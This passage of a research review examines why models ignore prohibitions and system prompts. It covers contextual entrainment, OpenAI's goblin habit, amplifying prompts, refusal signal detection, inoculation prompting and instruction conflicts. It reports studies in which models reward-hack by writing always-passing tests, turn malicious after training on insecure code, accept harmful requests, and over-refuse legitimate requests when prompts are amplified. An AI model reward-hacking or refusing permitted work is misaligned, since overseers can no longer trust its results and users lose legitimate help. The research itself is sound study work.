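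Another 40% of failures showed a fall of more than 0.1 that was still too small, and the remaining 33% showed little change. Most failures are therefore cases of too little suppression, at least in this model and with one-word answers.

Rana also tested an attention pattern thought to indicate priming, in which the last position attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This pattern appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it can't be what makes a prohibition fail. But these figures are averages over every head and layer, so they could miss an effect carried by a few heads.

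Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for priming in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models about 5,000 prompts. Each prompt named a topic, told the model not to mention a word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that models became more likely to produce the word after the instruction, an effect they call ironic rebound. It was strongest when the added text was about the topic and weakest when the text was repetitive. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the opposite effect.

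But to chart the rebound, they compare the word's probability with its probability after the longest added texts, which followed the same instruction. A positive result means that the word is more probable soon after the prohibition than long after it. The claim about white bears requires the word to be more probable than if nobody had mentioned it, and this comparison doesn't test that.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for the forbidden concept inside the model, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the model's activations whether a concept is present. Even when the reply didn't use the forbidden word, the probes detected the concept much more strongly than they did for prompts that didn't involve it.

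That is unsurprising, since a model has to represent a word to avoid it. When the prompt forbade a concept, the signal at the last position peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas it stayed high when the prompt only mentioned the concept. Forbidding a concept therefore left a weaker signal there than mentioning it, which isn't a full white-bear effect. The signal also appeared when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

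### Any word in the prompt becomes more likely

Mentioning a word in a prompt can make a model more likely to say it, even when the prompt doesn't forbid it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango makes "Promotion" a more likely answer.

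In the better-known copying of sequences, a model that has seen B follow A predicts B when A appears again. Entrainment doesn't need A to reappear, but its size still depends on meaning. False statements produced a larger effect than true ones.

Entrainment can raise a word's score substantially without changing the model's answer. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about one country's capital, then asked for another's. The irrelevant city gained an average of 4.2 logits and rose from about 1,757th place in the vocabulary to 38th, but the right capital still came first, 7.7 logits ahead. Entrainment matters more for a word like "Paris" that would already be the top answer.

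Naming a word in a prohibition may therefore raise its probability while the meaning of the prohibition lowers it. In a made-up example, a word starts with a probability of 5% and naming it adds 2 to its logit. If the meaning of the prohibition subtracts 5, the probability falls to 0.3%, but if it subtracts only 1, the probability rises to 12.5%. This would explain how the same instruction can suppress a word in one prompt and promote it in another. It would also mean that naming the word can weaken a prohibition even when the word's probability falls overall. But none of these studies measured the two effects separately.

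*Llama See, Llama Do* tested single tokens. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the test to whole sentences and to 26 models from seven families. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied prompts full of "cat" labels.) Liu and Chu put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo and measured how much more probable the same sentence became as a reply, averaging the change in log-probability over its tokens.

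The effect was weaker in larger models. When the sentence was an opinion, the average gain per token was 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). These gains multiply a typical token's probability by about 50 and 29, respectively. The figures probably include ordinary sequence copying, because each token is scored after the earlier words of the same sentence.

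False statements about the subject of the question were an exception, as their effect grew slightly in larger models. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a different split in two older families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. In Cerebras-GPT, the gain from a false statement fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the gain from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. These trends don't predict whether larger models will avoid a forbidden word more reliably, because it is neither a false statement nor a random word.

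Liu and Chu found that a true but irrelevant sentence cut the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model from 79.4% to 44.7%. Instruction tuning reduced the drop, but the instruct model's accuracy still fell from 79.2% to 73.0%.

### Are the same heads always responsible?

Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to small sets of attention heads. For questions about capitals, they identified 36 such heads among Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024, and ablating them cut the irrelevant city's gain from 4.2 logits to 0.1. Searches on other kinds of fact, such as currencies or the colours of fruit, produced different sets, mostly between 3% and 10% of the heads. They concluded that the heads were specific to the kind of fact, and that researchers shouldn't expect a head to have the single fixed role implied by the labels "memory head" and "context head".

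Liu and Chu found more overlap. They ran separate searches on 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads found in at least half of the searches, which came to 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Ablating this shared set roughly halved the average effect, from 2.02 to 1.11, while ablating the same number of random heads did nothing. Ablating the set found for each kind of fact removed almost all of the effect, but it lowered accuracy on questions with no irrelevant sentence by 6.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the shared set.

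Zheng and Shi (2026) tested whether the heads are shared across relationships in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They used 19 kinds of relationship, including capitals, materials and types of animal, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They searched for 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of all the relationships, then repeated the search for each relationship separately. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches.

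They then measured how much of the right answer's lost lead was restored by ablating each set of heads. Ablating the mixed set restored 146% of it on average, and ablating the set found for the relationship being tested restored 140%. Figures above 100% mean that the right answer ended further ahead than it had been without the irrelevant sentence. A set found for one relationship worked better on similar relationships than on unrelated ones. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from a core of heads shared across relationships, with other heads contributing to particular kinds of fact. The main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

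None of this work on entrainment heads involved prohibitions, so nobody knows whether ablating these heads would help a model avoid a forbidden word. Mann and colleagues found that 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound effect they measured, but they didn't check whether these were entrainment heads.

### How should a prohibition be worded?

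Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". For example, it suggests asking for flowing paragraphs instead of forbidding markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bullet points. OpenAI offers similar advice in its help pages. Neither company gives test results for this advice, and Anthropic doesn't follow it strictly. One of its sample prompts tells the model not to start with "Here is" or "Based on", and the guide suggests deleting such openings afterwards if any still appear.

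The best direct test suggests that naming forbidden words in a prompt does far more to prevent their use than to cause it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play Taboo in Italian, using 194 cards. In this game, a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. Gemma-3-4b-it avoided all the forbidden words and their variants in 34.0% of descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed them.

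Reasoning before answering also seemed to help. With the forbidden words listed, gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time with reasoning and 72.2% without it. With neither the list nor reasoning, it complied 24.7% of the time. But the study compared naming the words with not forbidding them at all, so it didn't test whether another way of forbidding them would have worked better.

Tests of positive wording have mostly involved other kinds of instruction. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and changed only how the prompt expressed the limit. These are averages for eleven models:

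| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The positive version did well, but so did two of the negative ones. In a separate test of nine models, moving the number to the end of a longer positive sentence cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as low as the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. Sentence length and word order therefore also matter, and negative phrasing may not be the main problem.

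*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed coding instructions more than 99% of the time when the instructions matched their usual way of writing code, and about 9 percentage points less often when the instructions didn't. The paper suggests replacing "do not use Y" with explicit steps for using an alternative, but didn't test this.

Rana proposes three ways to avoid naming the word, also without testing them. A prompt could forbid a whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), ask for something else ("Use only general geographic terms"), or describe the word indirectly. Indirect description looks least promising, since Ramnauth and Scassellati found that describing a forbidden concept also leaves a trace of it in the model. Rana expects these rewordings to help when naming the word primes it, but not when the learned tendency is too strong.

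Prohibiting words the model was unlikely to use may also be pointless, since Rana's instruction had almost no average effect on such words. A line in a system prompt, such as OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins, puts the word into every conversation, including those where it would not otherwise have come up. It is unknown whether this does any harm in longer replies.

When a word must never appear, software can enforce the rule more reliably than a prompt. Candussio and colleagues set the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero. Gemma then produced valid descriptions 98.5% of the time, and nearly all the remaining failures came from giving away the word it was supposed to describe. The method can also block allowed words that begin the same way as a forbidden one. A second version waited until the model had completed a forbidden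 word, then went back and made it choose again. With that version, 96.4% of descriptions were valid. Developers who can't change the logits can instead search each finished reply for the word and request another reply if it appears.

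## Why do trained habits persist when the system prompt says otherwise?

Trained habits persist because a system prompt only shifts the probabilities of possible next tokens, and training often makes the habitual token so likely that this shift isn't enough to displace it. Some habits also depend partly on tokens that appear in every conversation, which remain when the system prompt is rewritten. The simplest example is a prompt that bans a word, but the same conflict arises when a prompt asks for a different manner or role.

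### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that the company accidentally taught its models. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the reply needs to communicate. By this definition, mentioning goblins is a tic when it recurs across many unrelated replies, but not when it happens once.

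The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from conversations with one system prompt. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" used a system prompt that asked for a playful, nerdy mentor. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. These figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response with the Nerdy prompt as without it. Even so, a third of the mentions came from conversations without the prompt.

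OpenAI found that the cause was a reward signal used during reinforcement learning to score how well replies suited the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Nobody had intended this, and the published parts of the Nerdy prompt don't mention creatures.

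The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. When an event is rare, multiplying its rate by a given factor adds about the same amount to its log-odds, whatever the starting rate. Suppose that training tripled the number of mentions per 10,000 replies, from 78 to 234 with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it. The log-odds would rise by about 1.1 in both cases, and the prompt would still make mentions 78 times as common. Training would have strengthened the general tendency without changing the prompt's effect. This would explain how the habit could spread everywhere and still look specific to the Nerdy personality.

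Reusing the models' own outputs probably made the habit worse. Developers often collect a model's replies during reinforcement learning and later use some of them as sample answers in training. If a few rewarded replies mention goblins, more of the next round of sample answers will too, and a model trained on those answers will write "goblin" even more readily. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the sample answers for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

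The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit was already in its weights, so it persisted without the prompt.

### How well did the ban work?

OpenAI's remedy for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, was to tell the model in its base instructions never to talk about goblins, five other named creatures, or any other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the text became public when OpenAI posted Codex's code on GitHub. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes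 Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, which quotes Ars Technica.

OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures with and without the ban, or whether the ban also suppressed relevant mentions. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so an outsider could make the comparison. OpenAI also did not separate how much the habit spread directly through reinforcement learning from how much it spread through reused outputs. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in any of the newest models.

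### Re-creating the goblins in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to habitually mention goblins. They generated thousands of replies that did so and trained copies of each model on them, each copy with a different one of 15 system prompts. One of these prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then tested every copy under the other prompts as well.

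In a further experiment, they first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again with one of three system prompts. These are the average shares of replies that mentioned goblins:

| Goblin training | With the later training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a particular system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then a particular one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

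Training with one system prompt produced a habit that almost never appeared under other prompts. After training with the Nerdy sentence, for example, the habit's rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that sentence than its average rate under other prompts. But if the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt, further training under one prompt strengthened it under the other prompts too.

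This makes reused outputs a plausible cause in ChatGPT, since goblins in ordinary sample answers would correspond to the first stage. It doesn't rule out direct transfer, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with sample answers, whereas OpenAI used rewards and much larger models.

Habits spread less to other prompts when the training prompt changed the model's internal state more. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations at the last input token over 10,000 web texts, once for each system prompt and once with none. The distance between a prompt's average and the no-prompt average correlated with how closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt, at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. "You are a helpful assistant" barely changes the activations, and habits learned under it spread widely. In Llama, the goblin rate was 60.1% under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts.

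They also tested which tokens the habit depended on. While the trained model read a prompt, they replaced its activations in one layer with the untrained model's, either at the system prompt or at the markers that open the assistant's turn. Goblins appeared less often when they replaced the activations at the system prompt for a narrow habit, or at the markers for a broad one. A new system prompt can influence the activations at the markers, but the markers themselves are the same in every chat and still cue the habit, which helps explain why a broad habit persists.

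The test prompts included OpenAI's ban on creatures, but Zhao and colleagues report only the average over all the prompts, so the ban's effect is unknown here too.

In two of their other experiments, a prompt that directly opposed a habit changed most of the model's answers, but not all of them. In the first, they trained Qwen3-4B to answer "ACCEPT" to harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%. In the second, they gave the original model a prompt to accept everything, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to only 76.1%.

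In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole. The model could earn full marks by writing its own test function that always passed. After training, it did this in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and not to resort to reward hacking. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so the ban had no detectable effect. However, the ban didn't say what counted as reward hacking, and every problem still named the test function that the model could replace.

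Changing the training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour when there was no system prompt. This cut cheating to 0.2% or less under all four test prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

### A weak student who gets the answers right

Playing a role can also conflict with training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. To measure the problem, they told five open models to act as a student who is bad at maths, then gave them school-level word problems. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91.0% of them, almost as many as the 92.5% it solved when told to act as a strong student.

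Other models followed the same kind of prompt much better than the Qwen models did. Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.0% of the problems as a weak student, compared with 83.5% as a strong student, and Olmo-3.1-32B solved 19.0%, compared with 89.0%. So the instruction was clear enough to follow, and the Qwen models' failure probably comes from how they were trained.

Resistance also varies between habits in the same model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six large models, and each adopted a requested format on at least 18 of 20 prompts. But when pressed to reveal its reasoning, GPT-5 gave the answer and withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts, which the other five models never did. When told to keep ethical concerns out of their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 objected or refused on 25 of 100 prompts and GPT-5 on 21, while the other four models did so only once in 400 responses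 combined. Developers may well want some of these habits to resist instructions, so persistence isn't always a failure of training.

### Turning up the system prompt

Dong and colleagues propose a way to strengthen a system prompt without retraining. At each token, they run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the intended system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combine the two sets of logits:

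- logits = z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)

Here z_sys contains the logits under the intended prompt, z_def contains those under the default, and α is the strength. An α of 0 gives the model's ordinary output.

Suppose that the right answer leads a wrong one by 5 logits under the default prompt and by 2 under the student prompt. The student prompt has taken away 3 logits, but the model still gives the right answer. With α = 1, the lead becomes 2 + (2 − 5) = −1, and the wrong answer wins. In effect, the method multiplies what the prompt does by 1 + α:

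| α | Effect of the student prompt | Right answer's lead | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | −6 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | −9 | −4 | 2% |

Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy as a weak student fell from 91.0% to 31.5% at α = 1 and to 11.0% at α = 2. This suggests that the student prompt was already changing the logits, but usually by too little to change the answer.

A model can also get problems wrong because the method has damaged its output. When the same model played a strong student, its accuracy went from 92.5% to 90.0% at α = 1, so damage probably explains little of the fall there. At α = 2 it dropped to 75.5%, so damage is harder to rule out. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the mistakes resemble a real student's.

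The method amplifies the effect a prompt already has, so a weak effect requires a large α. If the student prompt had reduced the lead only from 5 to 4.5, α would have to be greater than 9 to reverse it. Dong and colleagues found that instructions about format worked best at an α of about 0.5 to 1, while behaviour that opposes the usual helpfulness needed 1 to 2, roughly as the log-odds account predicts for stronger learned tendencies. At α = 1, strict compliance with format instructions rose in all five models, by an average of 3.1 points according to the paper's table (5.2 according to its text). At α = 2, compliance was lower than with no amplification in four of the five models.

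Running the model twice also roughly doubles the computation, and the developer must have access to the logits.

### What amplification costs

Dong and colleagues also tested models that were supposed to stay within a role. A medical assistant, for example, should answer medical questions and refuse to explain quantum mechanics. Some of the off-topic questions were disguised to trick the model into answering. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

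| Setting | Legitimate requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| α = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |

At α = 2, the model refused most off-topic requests but also more than half of the legitimate ones. Acceptance of legitimate requests fell in all five models. Yet the paper describes acceptance as stable or even increasing in its main discussion, but later acknowledges that the method often works by refusing too much.

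The researchers reduced this side effect by replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behavior, that of an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. With α = 3, Llama then accepted 96.2% of legitimate requests and refused 62.8% of off-topic ones, but only 4.8% of the disguised ones. The other four models refused fewer disguised requests than they did with no amplification, even though the paper presents handling these requests as a particular strength of the method.

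### Readier to refuse, or better at telling requests apart?

A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at recognising the requests it should refuse, or just that it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of requests that a model should refuse and does, and the false-alarm rate *FA*, the share that it should answer but refuses:

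- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the refusals separate the two kinds of request better. The criterion is the threshold for refusing, and a lower one means the model refuses more readily.

Dong and colleagues' figures for Llama's ordinary off-topic requests give these values:

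| Setting | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| α = 1, compared with the default prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| α = 2, compared with the default prompt | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| α = 3, compared with a description of the fault | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Amplifying the difference from the default prompt made Llama much more likely to refuse and worse at choosing what to refuse. In the other four models, the refusal threshold also fell, but d′ changed by less than 0.3, in no consistent direction. Using a description of the fault raised d′ in all five models, by 0.4 to 0.8. So a prompt can improve discrimination, at least when it describes the specific mistake and a second run of the model amplifies the contrast.

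Ordinary system prompts mostly shift a model's threshold for refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Some prompts emphasised refusing, and others emphasised answering, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. The average criterion, which measures this threshold, was 0.302 under the refusing prompts and 0.553 under the answering ones, and it was higher under the answering prompts for every model. Differences in d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes safe from unsafe requests, were smaller and varied between models.

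With d′ fixed at 2.4, close to the average in the study, those two criteria correspond to:

- Answering prompts: the model refuses 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones.
- Refusing prompts: the model refuses 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones.

More precise prompts had a similar effect. The criterion was 0.506 with vague prompts, 0.435 with explicit ones, and 0.363 with explicit ones that included a rule for uncertain cases. Discriminability barely changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively. A developer who adds detail to a safety prompt may therefore see more refusals and wrongly conclude that the model has become better at distinguishing requests that violate the policy from those that don't.

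The system prompts also shifted other behaviours without fully controlling them. Prompts calling for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and those emphasising refusal raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

These measurements have some weaknesses. The small model that classified the replies agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 responses from the newest commercial models. Those models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each received at most 30 of the requests used for d′, compared with 850 for the open models. The calculation also counts offering a safe alternative to a harmful request as a failure to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore measured how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not whether the model can recognise harm.

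The distinction also matters for OpenAI's ban, which makes an exception for relevant creatures. To follow the ban, the model has to leave out irrelevant mentions of goblins but keep relevant ones, such as those in an answer about folklore. If a prompt mostly shifts the threshold for mentioning goblins, as it does for refusals, the model will drop some relevant mentions as well as some irrelevant ones.

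### Habits as traits of a character

Marks and colleagues explain trained habits more broadly with what they call the persona selection model. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, post-training selects and refines the Assistant persona, and most of an AI assistant's behaviour follows from that character's traits. On this view, a system prompt is like a stage direction. The Assistant can play a weak student, but it is still a knowledgeable character, and its answers may reveal what it knows.

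The model also predicts that each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give this reply to this request. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable.

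If that is right, changing the request in the training prompt should change what the model learns, even when the reply stays the same. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. Models trained to write insecure code no longer became broadly harmful when the training prompts explicitly asked for such code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, without teaching bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

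Inoculation is good evidence that a prompt present during training affects which habit the model learns. It is weaker evidence that the model learns by inferring a character, because there is a simpler explanation: if the prompt already makes insecure code likely, training has less error to correct, so the general tendency changes less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work that supports this explanation by showing that prompts inoculated better when they brought out the unwanted trait more strongly before training. But the persona selection model can explain that result too, since a prompt that fully accounts for a reply leaves less to infer about the character.

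The goblins are hard to account for under either explanation. The Nerdy prompt called for playful language, so it should have worked as a partial inoculation, with goblins appearing mostly when the prompt was present. This happened in Zhao and colleagues' small models, but in OpenAI's the habit spread. One could answer that playfulness doesn't require goblins, so their use was still evidence of the Assistant's own taste. But that answer is compatible with either result, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to predict whether the habit would spread.

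### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation reduces a habit in ordinary conversations, but the model can still show it when the right cue appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine out of ten training runs, including this prompt in training prevented the model from identifying as Hitler without a system prompt. The behaviour came back under prompts very similar to the training prompt.

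Telling a model not to do something can even bring the habit back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to associate bad behaviour with a special token that stood for quarantine. Negating the instruction, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still produced the bad behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. The models seem to have learned a link between the cue and the behaviour that doesn't depend much on the sentence's meaning.

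In experiments on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a trained habit returned more strongly when the model's activations just before it replied were closer to its activations on the inoculated training prompts. This closeness predicted the habit's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, so the similar activations may not cause the habit to return.

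Inoculation has also worked less well when models are trained with rewards than when they are trained on sample answers. Zhao and colleagues tried it on their programming problems with a training prompt that described the loophole and invited the model to exploit it. Under other prompts, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers, compared with 42% to 55% without inoculation. It also lost most of the accuracy that the training would otherwise have added.

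### Does every habit belong to a character?

Some habits may be just words that training has reinforced. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a model's character as the sequences of words or tokens it repeats and the ways they link together. Developers can shape that character by controlling the language in the training data, for instance by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". On this view, OpenAI's models say "goblin" because training rewarded the word, and the explanation doesn't require an Assistant character that likes goblins.

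One of Marks and colleagues' own examples fits this view well. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the statement was correct, began its reply with "No", then contradicted itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. They suggest that the network was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also expects trick questions, and did it badly. It seems simpler to say that training had made "No" a very likely first word for this kind of question, whatever the preceding reasoning concluded.

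They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. Post-training adds some internal features that the base model lacks, often connected with refusals or with responses to false information, though in one study these made up less than 1% of all features. Trained preferences can also appear when the Assistant isn't speaking. In one experiment, a user's message described a coin toss in which heads would mean a probability problem about dice and tails would mean planning a mass poisoning. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

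Marks and colleagues can explain this as the Assistant's traits leaking into other voices, but they accept that it counts against treating a trained model as purely a text predictor. They also expect that much more post-training could make models less like characters, although they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and argues that persona theory already fails to fully explain how AI systems behave.

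If rewarding goblins had changed the Assistant's character, ordinary replies should also have picked up other nerdy traits, such as more jokes or more enthusiasm for science. If training had only reinforced some words, only those words should have spread. The model didn't overuse "frog", which hints at the second explanation, because a character who loved creatures presumably would have. But OpenAI tracked the spread by counting creature words and didn't report whether the rest of the Nerdy personality spread too.

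## What does a model do when its instructions disagree?

A model usually follows one instruction and drops the other without mentioning the conflict. A system prompt takes priority only to the extent that the model was trained to give it priority, so a user's request or the model's default character may override it.

### A ranking the model has to learn

Suppose a company's system prompt requires responses of at least ten sentences, and a user asks for a blog post of fewer than five sentences about a trip to Japan. Developers introduce the system and user roles mainly in post-training, so pretraining doesn't teach a model to favour the company's instruction.

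In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a ranking called the instruction hierarchy and trained a model to follow it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) says the ranking put the system message first, then the user's message, then the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI has since added a level for developers between the system and the user. In practice, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), the company that makes the model sets rules that nobody else can override, developers add instructions for their own product, and users' preferences come last.

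Guo and colleagues define the ranking using sets of replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that the *i*th role would accept, starting with the highest:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets overlap
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they don't

In the blog example, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. No reply can satisfy both, so the system prompt takes priority. This rule is meant to discard only the conflicting part of the user's message, so it has to be applied to each instruction separately. Taken literally, it would discard the whole message, including the request to write about Japan. The model should write about Japan in at least ten sentences.

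### Ten sentences or fewer than five?

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this case and five similar conflicts, such as English against French and capitals against lower case. The study combined each conflict with 100 writing tasks and ran each combination twice, once with each constraint in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 prompts. When given only one constraint, the six models tested followed it 80% to 91% of the time.

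The table shows how often replies satisfied only the higher-priority constraint. For the last column, the user's message contained both constraints, labelled "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and an instruction to follow the first over the second.

| Model | Winner in system prompt | With "You must always follow this constraint" | Labelled, with a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
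| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

The larger models could usually prioritize one constraint over another when the prompt stated which took priority. Putting a constraint in the system prompt was a much weaker cue to its priority.

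Putting a constraint in the system prompt could even be a disadvantage. Each constraint appeared there half the time, so a model that ignored the roles would follow the system prompt in 50% of the replies that satisfied exactly one constraint. GPT-4o-mini did so in 47.5%, Claude in 23.6% and Qwen in 14.4%. Claude and Qwen followed the user's message more often, perhaps because it came last and contained the task.

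Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, made this comparison directly by also testing conflicts in which both instructions were in the same message. Of their eight models, some gave the system prompt extra weight, some showed little difference, and some followed it less often than the same-message results predicted. Llama-3.1-8B, the most extreme of the last group, followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts.

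Geng and colleagues also measured the models' preferences by putting both constraints in the user's message, in both orders, without saying which should win. All six models preferred ten or more sentences to fewer than five, lower case to capitals, and leaving out specified keywords to including them. Their preferences on word count differed, with Qwen strongly preferring fewer than 50 words and Llama-3.1-8B more than 300.

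These preferences can look like obedience. In this made-up example, the model's preference for long replies adds 2 logits to them, and putting an instruction in the user's message adds 1.5 logits to it.

| System prompt asks for | User asks for | Log-odds of a long reply | System prompt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 sentences | Fewer than 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Fewer than 5 sentences | At least 10 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 3% |

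A developer who tested only the first case would conclude that the model usually follows the system prompt when the two conflict, although this model gives more weight to the user's instructions.

The models rarely pointed out the conflict. Qwen did so in 0.1% of replies, and Llama-3.1-70B, which did so most often, in 20.3%. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it almost never followed the user's constraint, but about half of those replies satisfied neither constraint.

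### Does a CEO outrank an intern?

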